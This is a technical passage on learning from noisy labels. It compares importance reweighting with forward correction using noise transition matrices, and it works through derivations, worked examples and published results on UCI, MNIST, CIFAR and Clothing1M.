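Liu and Tao tested reweighting on six two-class datasets from the public UCI repository, covering breast cancer, diabetes, German credit, heart disease, image segments and thyroid disease. The smallest has 215 examples and the largest 2,086. They randomly split each dataset ten times into 75% for training and 25% for testing, and flipped only the training labels. The flip rates for the two classes were 20% and 20%, 30% and 10%, or 40% and 40%.

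The experiments used linear classifiers and kernel classifiers, which can learn curved boundaries, each with the hinge loss and the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes). The baselines included uncorrected training and two methods from Natarajan and colleagues. The first, the unbiased loss, is backward correction for two classes. The second, label-dependent costs, gives more weight to mistakes on one recorded label than on the other. One version of reweighting estimated the flip rates from the noisy posterior, and the other chose them by cross-validation. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over all datasets and flip rates.

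| Classifier and loss | Uncorrected | Label-dependent costs | Backward | Reweighting, estimated rates | Reweighting, cross-validated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, hinge | 75.0 | 75.4 | – | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| Kernel, logistic | 71.8 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 73.2 |
| Linear, hinge | 75.0 | 76.1 | – | 75.7 | 76.8 |
| Linear, logistic | 75.1 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.4 |

Hinge loss has no backward entries because the negative multipliers make the corrected loss non-convex, and Liu and Tao did not implement it. They tested a method that combines several kernels only in the first setting, where it reached 68.2%.

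Reweighting with cross-validated rates has the highest average in every row, but it beats no correction by only 1.4 to 1.8 points. With the kernel hinge loss, the standard deviations between splits ranged from about 1 to 13 points across all methods. The breast cancer test set has 66 patients, so misclassifying one more patient changes the result by 1.5 points. Few of the comparisons on individual datasets are therefore informative.

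The average gain also depends heavily on a single dataset. With the kernel hinge loss, reweighting improved accuracy on breast cancer by 7.8 points, from 63.1% to 70.9%, averaged over the three noise settings. On the other five datasets, the average gain was about 0.2 points, and accuracy fell on the image and thyroid data. In the breast cancer data, 71% of patients belong to the larger class, so the reweighted classifier did only about as well as one that always predicts that class, and the uncorrected classifier did worse.

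The cross-validated rates were often far from the true ones. On the diabetes data, with true rates of 0 and 40%, cross-validation chose 29% and 21% on average. The last column therefore shows how well reweighting works with two tuned rates, rather than with a correct noise matrix.

A test on artificial data comes closer to that. Liu and Tao generated 1,000 two-dimensional points, separated the classes with a straight line and gave every method the true flip rates. Reweighting was more accurate than the baselines, although it still had to estimate the noisy posterior. Uncorrected classifiers did very badly when the flip rates were unequal. The artificial data suit the method unusually well because no point is ambiguous and densities are easy to estimate in two dimensions.

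## How the two methods treat the same example and what theory predicts

The reverse posterior, the probability of each clean label given the input and the recorded label, controls the size of the correction in both methods. With $q = T^\top p$, the model's estimate of it is $r_i = T_{i\tilde y}\,p_i/q_{\tilde y}$. Setting $i = \tilde y$ gives the entry for the recorded label itself:

$$r_{\tilde y} = T_{\tilde y\tilde y}\,\frac{p_{\tilde y}}{q_{\tilde y}} = T_{\tilde y\tilde y}\,w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{r_{\tilde y}}{T_{\tilde y\tilde y}}.$$

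The importance weight therefore uses one entry of the reverse posterior, while forward correction uses all of them. The gradients on the logits show what this changes. Write $e_i$ for the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere:

$$\text{cross-entropy: } p - e_{\tilde y}, \qquad \text{reweighting: } w\,(p - e_{\tilde y}), \qquad \text{forward: } p - r = \sum_i r_i\,(p - e_i).$$

Forward correction averages the gradients for all possible clean labels, weighted by their probabilities. Reweighting keeps the gradient for the recorded label and changes only its length.

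The table gives the three gradients for the photograph with predictions (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) for cat, dog and truck. Training raises a logit when its entry is negative. The last row averages over the recorded labels, assuming the predictions equal the clean posterior.

| Recorded label | Cross-entropy | Forward | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (−0.20, 0.15, 0.05) | (−0.17, 0.12, 0.05) | (−0.28, 0.21, 0.07) |
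| dog | (0.80, −0.85, 0.05) | (0.17, −0.21, 0.04) | (0.32, −0.34, 0.02) |
| truck | (0.80, 0.15, −0.95) | (0.80, 0.15, −0.95) | (0.89, 0.17, −1.06) |
| average | (0.225, −0.23, 0.005) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the dog row, the cat and truck entries under reweighting are each 39% of the predicted probability of their class. Under forward correction, the cat entry is 21% and the truck entry is 74%. Annotators label 30% of cats as dogs but only 10% of trucks, so a dog label is weaker evidence against cat than against truck, which reweighting does not account for.

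Forward correction can even raise the score of a class other than the recorded label. Suppose the model predicts (0.15, 0.05, 0.80) for cat, dog and truck, and the label is dog. The forward gradient is (−0.11, −0.21, 0.33), which raises the scores of both dog and cat, because a cat is more likely than a truck to be mislabelled as a dog. The reweighted gradient is (0.04, −0.28, 0.24), which raises only the score of dog.

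### When the two methods coincide

For some noise matrices, these differences disappear. Suppose that within each column of $T$ all the off-diagonal entries are the same, so that every wrong class receives label $j$ at one rate $b_j$. Because the rows sum to 1, the diagonal entry then exceeds $b_j$ by the same amount in every column, $a = 1 - \sum_j b_j$, and $q_j = a\,p_j + b_j$. For a class $k$ other than the recorded one, the forward gradient is

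$$p_k\left(1 - \frac{b_{\tilde y}}{q_{\tilde y}}\right) = p_k\,\frac{a\,p_{\tilde y}}{q_{\tilde y}} = a\,w\,p_k,$$

and for the recorded class it is $a\,w\,(p_{\tilde y} - 1)$. This is $a$ times the reweighted gradient, for every example and every class. The equality is plain algebra. It assumes that the weights come from the current predictions and that the code holds them constant during backpropagation.

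Every two-class matrix has this form, because each column has only one off-diagonal entry. Symmetric noise also has this form, with any number of classes. In both cases, reweighting with the model's own weights is the same as forward correction with a larger learning rate. With the cat and dog rates, $a$ is 0.6. If the model assigns an animal an 80% probability of being a cat, a dog label pushes the dog logit up by 0.38 under reweighting and by 0.6 × 0.38 = 0.23 under forward correction.

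An experiment with symmetric noise is therefore weak evidence about which method is better. Bae and colleagues tested both methods with the exact matrix and symmetric noise, and the average accuracies were within 1.2 points of each other. The methods can differ meaningfully only when there are at least three classes and the errors go to particular classes, as in the CIFAR-10 test where trucks are the only images mislabeled as automobiles.

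### The solution both methods share

The two methods have the same solution for any pattern of noise, given unlimited data and a model that can assign any probabilities to each input. Patrini and colleagues proved this for forward correction. For reweighting, it follows from risk consistency when the weights are correct, and from the average gradient in the previous section when the model computes the weights itself.

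That gradient showed that reweighting stops only at the clean posterior, and the same is true of forward correction. Averaged over the noisy labels, the forward gradient on the logit of class $k$ is

$$p_k\Big(1 - \sum_j T_{kj}\,\frac{\tilde\eta_j}{q_j}\Big).$$

A softmax never returns zero, so the updates stop only when the bracket is zero for every class. Because the rows of $T$ sum to 1, this happens when every ratio $\tilde\eta_j/q_j$ is 1. If $T$ is invertible, it happens only then. With an exact matrix, any difference between the methods in practice must therefore come from limited data, a limited model or the optimisation path.

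### Limited data

Limited data alone does not make the two methods give different estimates. Suppose 100 annotators label one photograph, 60 of them as cat and 40 as dog, and the model can assign any probability to that photograph independently of the others. Both methods then solve $0.1 + 0.6\eta = 0.60$ and get $\eta = 0.83$. Because they solve the same equations, they magnify sampling error equally. In the three-class example, moving 0.01 of noisy probability from dog to cat moves 0.017 of clean probability.

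The two methods can differ once inputs share parameters, as they do in any useful model. Forward correction with cross-entropy is then maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Its loss is the negative logarithm of $(T^\top p)_{\tilde y}$, the probability the model gives the recorded label. Economists used this idea well before it appeared in deep learning. Hausman (1998), in *Misclassification of the Dependent Variable in a Discrete-Response Setting*, used a modified maximum likelihood estimator to correct for responses recorded in the wrong category.

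A classical result, the Cramér-Rao bound, then favours forward correction. As Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, no consistent estimator has a lower mean squared error in large samples than maximum likelihood. Strictly, this covers only regular estimators, which excludes artificial ones tuned to do well at particular parameter values. The model must also be well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities, and $T$ must be exact.

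A one-parameter example lets us calculate how much this helps. Suppose many photographs share the clean posterior (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), and the model's ratio of dogs to trucks is already fixed at the correct 3 to 1, so only the cat logit remains to be learned. By a standard formula, the variance of the estimate from $n$ labels is the variance of the per-label gradient divided by $n$ times the square of the rate at which the average gradient changes with the cat logit.

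| Labels and method | Gradient variance | Rate of change | Variance × $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean labels, cross-entropy | 0.160 | 0.160 | 6.3 |
| noisy labels, forward | 0.057 | 0.057 | 17.6 |
| noisy labels, reweighting with the model's own weights | 0.118 | 0.080 | 18.4 |
| noisy labels, reweighting with exact weights | 0.118 | 0.160 | 4.6 |

Reweighting with its own weights needs about 5% more labels than forward correction for the same precision. In the two-class and symmetric cases, the two methods give identical estimates and so need the same number. The noise itself has a much larger effect. Forward correction needs 2.8 times as many labels as training on clean ones. No method can avoid this kind of increase, since Feng and colleagues prove that a noisy label never carries more information about the clean posterior than a clean label does.

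The last row appears to violate the bound, and even outperforms clean labels, because its exact weights already contain most of what the model is trying to learn. Computing them requires the true clean posterior, so the comparison is unfair. If a first model estimates the weights from the same noisy labels, the bound applies to the whole procedure.

Ge and colleagues extend the case for maximum likelihood to finite samples under covariate shift, where the training inputs differ from the test inputs but the labels follow the same rule. They prove that, for well-specified models, no algorithm beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Under label noise the rule for the labels changes, so the counterpart of their estimator is forward correction rather than uncorrected training. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are approximately well specified, which would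 favour forward correction for neural networks. But their theorem also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the sample is large relative to the number of parameters, and neither is usually true for large networks. They also note that unweighted fitting can be provably suboptimal for kernel models, which have no fixed number of parameters.

### A model that is too simple

When no setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities, maximum likelihood finds the model closest to the distribution that produced the training data. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) warns that this model can differ drastically from the best one for the test distribution. Forward correction trains on the noisy distribution, so it finds the best fit to the noisy posterior.

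Reweighting with correct weights doesn't have this problem, because Liu and Tao's proven guarantee covers every classifier in the chosen family, whether or not the family contains the truth. With enough data, the classifier with the lowest weighted loss therefore performs nearly as well on clean labels as the best classifier in the family.

To see the size of the effect, suppose half of the animals in a dataset have pointed ears and half have floppy ears. Cats make up 60% of the pointed-eared animals, and all the floppy-eared animals are dogs. The model has one parameter, $s$, which is the probability it assigns to cat for pointed ears and to dog for floppy ears, so it cannot match the true probabilities of 0.6 and 1 at the same time. As before, annotators mislabel 30% of cats and 10% of dogs.

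| Training with unlimited data | Learned $s$ | Expected loss on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| clean labels | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| noisy labels, correct weights | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| noisy labels, forward | 0.84 | 0.506 |
| noisy labels, no correction | 0.68 | 0.536 |

On clean labels, the best compromise is 0.8, the average of the share of cats among the pointed-eared animals (0.6) and the share of dogs among the floppy-eared ones (1). Training on the noisy labels with correct importance weights gives the same value. Without correction, the model averages the corresponding shares of recorded labels, 0.46 and 0.90, which gives 0.68.

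Forward correction overshoots because likelihood gives more weight to a misfit where the labels are more predictable. At $s = 0.84$, the model predicts that annotators will record "cat" for 60% of pointed-eared animals and 20% of floppy-eared ones. Because 20% is further from one half than 60% is, the floppy-eared group gets about 1.5 times the weight and pulls $s$ towards 1. With symmetric noise, the two groups would get equal weight in this example, and forward correction would also give 0.80.

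Forward correction still removes about five sixths of the damage in this case, and all four models predict cat for pointed ears and dog for floppy ears. The models with lower clean risk therefore give better probabilities but are no more accurate. Ge and colleagues likewise limit their claim for weighting in misspecified models to certain worst cases.

The advantage of reweighting also depends on where the weights come from. If the one-number model computes its own weights, the advantage disappears. The model converges to 0.84, as it does under forward correction, because the two methods' gradients are proportional when there are two classes. With more classes and uneven errors, it converges to a third value, which in general minimises neither the clean risk nor the forward loss.

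Reweighting keeps its advantage only if the weights come from a separate, more flexible reference model. Risk consistency is not a reason to prefer reweighting for a large network that computes its own weights.

### Differences along the way

With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the factor $a$ is 0.11, so the reweighted gradient is nine times as long as the forward gradient. If both methods use the same learning rate under plain stochastic gradient descent, reweighting therefore takes steps nine times as large. A fixed amount of weight decay is also nine times weaker relative to the reweighted gradient than to the forward gradient. Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, largely removes the difference in step size. With other optimisers, each method needs its own learning rate for a fair comparison.

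Forward correction minimises one fixed function of the parameters, so its training loss shows whether optimisation is making progress. Reweighting with weights computed from the model's own predictions generally has no such function, because the weights change after every update while the gradient treats them as constants. The weighted loss can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the fit. The forward loss on the same noisy labels is better to monitor, even when the model is trained by reweighting.

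A point where the updates stop also does not necessarily attract the model. For the annotators with swapped buttons, who never record the correct class, $a$ is −1, and reweighting moves the model in exactly the opposite direction from forward correction.

Forward correction fixes a confident mistake about as slowly as reweighting does when the importance weights come from the model's own predictions. When the model is 99% sure that a dog is a cat, the average push towards dog is 0.02 under forward correction and 0.03 under this kind of reweighting. Reweighting with correct weights avoids the delay, so a good reference model helps most early in training, when the model's own predictions are least reliable.

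## What an inaccurate matrix does to each method

An error in the noise matrix carries over to the corrected probabilities, usually in the same way for both methods. Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of cats and 20% of dogs, and a photograph shows a cat with probability 0.9. The probability that an annotator labels it a cat is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The clean probability that training infers from 0.74 depends on the assumed matrix.

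If we assume 10% errors each way, forward correction solves $0.1 + 0.8p = 0.74$ and gets 0.80, so some of the annotators' mistakes remain in the prediction. If we assume 30%, the equation is $0.3 + 0.4p = 0.74$, and its solution is 1.10. Under this matrix, even an example that is certainly a cat would be labeled "cat" with a probability of only 0.7, so forward correction pushes the prediction to 1 to get as close to 0.74 as it can.

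The next table adds the importance weights that Liu and Tao's formula gives when the noisy posterior is exact.

| Assumed errors each way | Solution for the probability of cat | Weight of a cat label | Weight of a dog label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.90 | 1.22 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 1.10 | 1.49 | −0.38 |

In the last row, the average weighted loss for a prediction $p$ is $-1.10\log p + 0.10\log(1-p)$, which falls without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Replacing the negative weight with zero removes the second term, so the loss is lowest at $p = 1$, as with forward correction. If the network computes the importance weights itself, they are never negative, but with two classes the gradient is proportional to the forward gradient, so the prediction still ends up at 1.

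For a true rate $\rho$ and an assumed rate $\hat\rho$, both below one half and equal in the two directions, the solution is

$$\hat p - \tfrac12 = \frac{1-2\rho}{1-2\hat\rho}\left(\eta - \tfrac12\right).$$

Assuming too little noise pulls probabilities towards one half, and assuming too much pushes them away. Neither moves a probability across one half, so a symmetric mistake leaves the predicted class unchanged. But under heavy noise, the probabilities are very sensitive to the assumed noise rate. Overestimating the rate by one percentage point increases a probability's distance from one half by 3% when the true rate is 20%, and by 25% when it is 45%.

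### Mistakes about the direction of the errors

Now suppose annotators mislabel 40% of cats and no dogs, while we still assume 20% each way. If the classes are equally common, 20% of all labels are wrong in both cases, so someone who knows only the overall error rate could easily make this mistake. The noisy probability of cat is $0.6\eta$, and forward correction solves

$$0.2 + 0.6p = 0.6\eta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \eta - 0.33.$$

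With the inaccurate matrix, forward correction lowers every probability of cat by 1/3, or to zero if the result would be negative. The model calls an animal a dog whenever its clean probability of cat is below 0.83, so it misclassifies every animal between 0.50 and 0.83. Reweighting makes the same mistake because it gives a wrong dog label on an unmistakable cat a weight of 0.83 instead of 0. An uncorrected model also switches from dog to cat at 0.83, so correcting with this matrix doesn't fix any of the predicted classes.

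For two classes, the predicted class depends only on the *difference* between the assumed rates. If that difference is off by $d$, the point at which the prediction changes moves by

$$\frac{d}{2\,(1-\rho_1-\rho_2)}.$$

Here $d$ is 0.4 and the shift is 0.4/1.2 = 0.33. An audit keeps the shift much smaller. In the earlier example, where annotators mislabel 30% of cats and 10% of dogs, checking 200 cats gave an interval of 24% to 36% for the cat rate. If the rate for dogs is right, the threshold moves by 0.05 at either end of that interval, so the model misclassifies only animals whose clean probability of cat lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

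### The general case

With any number of classes, a flexible model trained with the assumed matrix $\hat T$ solves $\hat T^\top p = T^\top \eta$. Its prediction is therefore

$$p = U^\top \eta, \qquad U = T\,\hat T^{-1}.$$

This is the formula for noisy labels with $U$ in place of $T$, so the corrected model behaves like an uncorrected one trained on labels with noise matrix $U$, the noise left over after the correction. Assuming a noise rate of 10% when the true rate is 20% leaves 12.5% symmetric noise. Assuming 30% gives a leftover rate of −25%, which is impossible for real labels, and predictions for clear inputs stay at 0 or 1. In that case, with three or more classes, the two methods can give different answers, as they can when the model is too simple.

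*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* gives an example with five classes. The clean posterior is (0.15, 0.28, 0.25, 0.30, 0.02), and two entries in one row of the assumed matrix are each wrong by 0.05. The inferred posterior is about (0.16, 0.27, 0.28, 0.26, 0.03), so the predicted class changes from the fourth to the third. This small error changes the prediction because the input is very ambiguous, with the clean probabilities of three classes within 0.05 of each other. The same error would not change the prediction for a clear photograph.

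### The cost of estimation in the 2017 experiments

Patrini and colleagues trained each network once with the exact matrix and once with a matrix from their anchor-point estimator. The table shows accuracy in percent at the highest level of asymmetric noise.

| Dataset and noise | No correction | Forward, exact matrix | Forward, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60% | 53.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
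| CIFAR-10, 14 layers, 60% | 57.6 | 84.5 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers, 60% | 53.6 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |
| Film reviews, simple network, 40% | 58.1 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| Film reviews, LSTM, 40% | 71.4 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

Patrini and colleagues report that estimating the matrix lowers accuracy by a median of 10 points, with drops ranging from 0.5 to more than 52. They attribute the collapse in accuracy on CIFAR-100 to the combination of heavy noise and only 500 images per class.

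The noise level alone can explain the result. The anchor-point estimator works only if each diagonal entry of $T$ is the largest in its column. In the CIFAR-100 test, 60% of the images in each class carry the label of the next class in the group, and 40% keep their own. The image most likely to carry a given label therefore belongs to the class before it. As a result, the estimator fills all 100 rows of $T$ from the wrong class. Even with unlimited data, the corrected network would name the wrong class for nearly every image.

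On MNIST, the same thing happens to some of the digits. The noise turns 60% of fives into sixes and 60% of sixes into fives, so the estimator swaps their rows. It also estimates the row for sevens from an image of a two, because 60% of twos carry the label 7 and only 40% of sevens do. The estimated rows for twos and sevens are therefore the same, and the corrected loss can't separate the two digits. Fives, sixes and sevens make up about three tenths of the images, which accounts for most of the 32-point drop. On CIFAR-10, only cats and dogs violate the condition, and the drop is about 10 points. In the film reviews, neither class violates it, and the LSTM lost almost nothing, although the simpler network lost 8 points.

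These results show that the estimator can fail completely when most labels of a class are wrong. A small audit would quickly reveal noise this severe. The results provide little evidence about how well the estimator works under milder noise.

Results just short of that point are erratic. *Do We Need to Penalize Variance of Losses* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2022) tested pair noise, in which all the mislabeled examples of a class get the label of one other class. At a noise rate of 45%, the diagonal entry is still the largest in its column, but only narrowly, at 0.55 against 0.45. Forward correction with an estimated matrix reached 83.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this rate, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points over five runs. At a rate of 20%, it reached 90.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The estimator may have picked an image of the wrong class in some of the runs at 45% but not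 in others, which would explain the wide spread.

### Many classes with few examples each

The runs with 20% noise are a fairer test of the effect of the number of classes, because the diagonal condition holds there. On CIFAR-10, replacing the exact matrix with the estimated one changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +0.7 points. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 64.2% with asymmetric noise and from 64.0% to 58.6% with symmetric noise. Uncorrected training reached 63.5% and 57.9%, respectively, so using the estimated matrix removed most of the benefit of forward correction.

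A matrix for ten classes has 90 free entries, and one for 100 classes has 9,900, but CIFAR-100 has no more training images than CIFAR-10. With 20% symmetric noise, each wrong label has a probability of about 0.002, so a class of 500 images contains about one example of it. That is too few to estimate the entry reliably, even if every true class were known. The anchor-point estimator takes the whole row from the network's output for a single image, and small errors add up. If the 99 wrong-class entries of a row are each too high by 0.001, the row gives a noise rate of about 30% instead of 20%.

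Heavy noise makes the matrix even harder to estimate. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) examined the minimum-volume method and found that, with symmetric noise, a smaller error in the estimated matrix usually went with higher accuracy. Above 50% noise, the error grew sharply and accuracy dropped. This correlation does not establish how much of the drop the matrix error caused, because heavier noise makes the classifier harder to train even with an exact matrix.

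To isolate the effect of matrix errors, Lin and colleagues added random positive amounts to every entry of the true matrix, rescaled it and gave the result to both methods. For ten classes with 20% symmetric noise, their strongest setting would raise the assumed share of wrong labels to about 58%, so the test mainly covers overestimated noise. Reweighting became less accurate as these errors grew, but its accuracy fell much more slowly when Lin and colleagues also rewarded variation among the losses, which reduces the influence of examples with a large loss.

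### T-revision

*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* proposes repairing the estimate during training. The method, called T-revision, has four steps:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels with the ordinary loss, and use the anchor-point estimator to get a first matrix $\hat T$.
2. Train a classifier with the reweighted loss, keeping $\hat T$ fixed.
3. Add a correction $\Delta T$, which starts at zero, and train it together with the classifier. The loss for one example is now

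$$-\frac{p_{\tilde y}}{\big((\hat T + \Delta T)^\top p\big)_{\tilde y}}\,\log p_{\tilde y}.$$

4. Keep the version that predicts held-out noisy labels with the fewest errors.

The reweighted loss estimates the clean loss only when the matrix is already right, so lowering it does not necessarily improve the matrix, even though a good matrix should make the clean loss small. The correction appears only in the denominator of the weight, so raising any entry of the matrix lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever the labels are. For the photograph labelled dog with predictions (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), adding 0.01 to each entry of the dog column lowers the weighted loss from 0.75 to 0.73. Requiring each row to sum to 1 would limit this, because one entry could then rise only if another in its row fell. The paper describes this constraint but does not apply it in its experiments.

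Raising all entries by similar amounts makes the matrix more like one for symmetric noise. This moves the matrix toward the true one if an overconfident network has underestimated the noise and the noise is symmetric. All the artificial noise in the paper's experiments is symmetric, which may partly explain why the revised matrices were closer to the true ones.

To test the method without anchor points, the experimenters removed the 20% of CIFAR images in each class that a network classified most confidently, then added noise to the rest. The table shows mean accuracy in percent over five runs.

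| Dataset and noise | Anchor points | Forward | Forward, revised | Reweighting | Reweighting, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | kept | 85.6 | 88.1 | 86.8 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | removed | 84.8 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | kept | 77.9 | 81.1 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | removed | 74.3 | 77.1 | 77.7 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | kept | 57.8 | 62.1 | 58.4 | 65.4 |
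| CIFAR-100, 20% | removed | 56.2 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | kept | 44.7 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | removed | 39.3 | 44.6 | 39.3 | 44.8 |

Revision raised accuracy in every row, usually by 2 to 7 points, but by less than one point on MNIST, where accuracy was already high. On the real noise of Clothing1M, it raised reweighting from 71.0% to 74.2% and forward correction from 71.8% to 72.3%. Part of the gain could come from extra training, because the revised networks go through an additional stage with a different optimiser and a very low learning rate, and there is no comparison with the same stage run on a fixed matrix.

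Removing the anchor points also left a smaller and harder training set, so a less accurate noise matrix explains only part of the losses in the table. Co-teaching, which uses no noise matrix, lost between 0.7 and 2.4 points from the same change. Forward correction and reweighting lost clearly more than co-teaching only on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, where they fell by about 5 points and co-teaching by 1.3.

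T-revision did less well in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, which included asymmetric and pair noise. It beat plain reweighting in 11 of 18 settings. With 45% pair noise on MNIST, it reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for reweighting. Most entries of the true matrix are zero in pair noise, so a method that tends to raise every entry would probably do poorly. However, T-revision's results with 45% pair noise on MNIST also varied by 8 points between runs.

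### Two variants from 2025

A student project at the University of Sydney, *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?*, tried to use T-revision and found that the loss became negative. The students traced this to negative values in the initial correction. If such values make the denominator of the weight negative, gradient descent pushes it back towards zero from below, and the loss falls without limit. They dropped the original method and tested two replacements:

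- The Alpha variant multiplies the correction by 0.01 and sets negative entries of the matrix to zero.
- The Softmax variant passes each row of the corrected matrix through a softmax, so that it is always a valid set of probabilities.

The second change distorts the matrix because a softmax turns the row (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) into (0.38, 0.25, 0.19, 0.19), which more than doubles the assumed noise. On images from four clothing classes with this noise, the relative error of the matrix was 0.51 to 0.59 with the Softmax variant and 0.05 to 0.06 with the Alpha variant.

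The Softmax variant was nevertheless more accurate in five of six comparisons across three datasets and two types of network. The largest difference was on a four-class version of CIFAR-10, where it reached 86.2% and the Alpha variant 85.0%. The distorted matrix overestimates the noise but keeps the largest entries in the right places, so it should rarely change the predicted class. Both variants also fine-tune an already trained network at a low learning rate, which may matter more than the matrix. With the larger network at 30% noise, the Alpha variant slightly beat forward correction with the exact matrix, by 96.3% to 96.2%.

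The results also don't show that revision improves the matrix. The students started from the average of ten anchor-point estimates, and with the larger network at 30% noise, averaging had already cut the error from 0.103 to 0.048. The Alpha variant lowered it only to 0.047, and the ten revised matrices were identical to more than ten decimal places, although each run used a different random split of the data. In one setting, the error fell from 0.058 to 0.009, but the runs varied so little that it is hard to attribute the drop to learning from the labels. The results are more useful as evidence that averaging several estimates improves a matrix with little effort.

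### Signs of a wrong matrix

An overestimate of the noise shows up in the predictions if the data contain clear examples. In the example with 20% errors each way, assuming 30% makes the model predict exactly 0 for every photograph whose clean probability of cat is below 0.17, and exactly 1 for every photograph where it is above 0.83. Many predictions of exactly 0 or 1 on photographs that people find ambiguous may therefore mean that the assumed noise rate is too high.

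Overconfident predictions do not prove that the matrix is inaccurate, because a network that has memorised its labels is also overconfident. Feng and colleagues observed overfitting under forward correction even with the exact matrix. The training loss helps to distinguish the two problems. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (Toner and Storkey, 2023) considers two classes with no ambiguous inputs and 40% symmetric noise. A model that predicts the noisy posterior perfectly has a forward loss of 0.673, while one that fits every recorded label can reach 0.511. A training loss well below 0.673 therefore suggests memorisation.

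When the weights come from an estimate of the noisy posterior, it helps to count the negative ones before clipping them, because large negative weights on many examples suggest either a wrong matrix or a poor estimate of the posterior. With the right matrix, estimation errors should make some weights only slightly negative. If the model puts the noisy probability of dog at 0.19 instead of 0.20 for an example that is certainly a cat, the weight of a dog label is −0.09. If the model correctly estimates 0.20 but the matrix assumes 30% errors instead of 20%, the weight is −1.25.

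The most direct check of $\hat T$ uses held-out examples. It multiplies each of the corrected model's predictions by $\hat T^\top$, averages the results within groups of similar predictions, and compares each average with the frequencies of the recorded labels in that group. For example, if $\hat T$ has a 30% error rate but the true rate is 20%, the multiplied predictions imply about 700 "cat" labels among 1,000 photographs of unmistakable cats, but annotators will have recorded about 800. The standard error is about 14, so the gap is far too large to be chance. Comparing totals over the whole dataset is not enough, because with two equally common classes and symmetric noise, half of the labels are "cat" whatever the error rate.

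This check can also catch a matrix that assigns the errors to the wrong class. If annotators never mislabel dogs but the matrix gives a 20% rate of dogs being labeled as cats, the model predicts 200 cat labels among 1,000 unmistakable dogs, while the data contain none.

Noisy labels alone are not enough to reliably detect an underestimated noise rate, because several matrices can fit them equally well. If 20% of the labels are wrong but the matrix assumes 10%, the model can still match the noisy labels exactly by giving an unmistakable cat a probability of 0.875 of being a cat. The only hint is that its clean predictions never exceed 0.875, even on obvious photographs. An expert can settle the matter by labeling held-out photographs. If nearly all the animals that the model gives a probability of about 0.875 of being cats are in fact cats, the matrix contains too little noise.

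## Preventing the model from memorising wrong labels

A correct noise matrix does not stop a large network from eventually memorising individual wrong labels. Feng and colleagues showed this by training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using forward correction with the exact $T$ (the oracle matrix). They trained for 800 epochs, compared with 120 in their standard runs. At first, the corrected network was more accurate on clean test images than an uncorrected one, especially on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy then peaked and declined until the correction gave no benefit.

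Estimation error can't explain this decline, because there was none. The cause is that the network sees only one label for each photograph.

### What a network memorises under forward correction

Suppose a photograph has the recorded label $j$, and the network can choose its prediction for that photograph independently of all the others. The forward loss is

$$-\log \sum_k T_{kj}\,p_k.$$

The sum is an average of the entries in column $j$, the recorded label's column, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The sum is largest, and the loss therefore lowest, when the model assigns probability 1 to the class with the largest entry in that column.

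In the cat, dog and truck matrix, the largest entry of every column is on the diagonal. The forward loss on a photograph labelled dog is therefore lowest when the network predicts "dog" with certainty, whatever the photograph shows. The same is true of symmetric noise below the threshold of $(K-1)/K$. A network that minimises the forward loss on every photograph reproduces all the recorded labels, as an uncorrected network does. It also gives each of those labels a probability of 1, so it loses the accurate probabilities that are the other benefit of the correction.

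With heavy asymmetric noise, the largest entry in a column can be off the diagonal. In the CIFAR-10 test of Patrini and colleagues, 60% of trucks are labelled automobile, 60% of birds airplane and 60% of deer horse, while 60% of cats are labelled dog and 60% of dogs cat. The cat column contains 0.4 for cats and 0.6 for dogs, and the dog column contains the reverse, so a network that memorises under forward correction predicts "dog" for every photograph labelled cat and "cat" for every one labelled dog. In the other eight columns, the diagonal entry is the largest, so the network predicts the recorded label.

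| True class | Predictions that match the true class, no correction | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|
| airplane, automobile, frog, horse, ship | 100% | 100% |
| bird, deer, truck | 40% | 40% |
| cat, dog | 40% | 60% |
| all ten classes | 70% | 74% |

Forward correction does not help with the trucks here, although the matrix records that most of them are labelled "automobile". An automobile always gets that label and a truck gets it 60% of the time, so the class automobile explains any single "automobile" label better than the class truck does.

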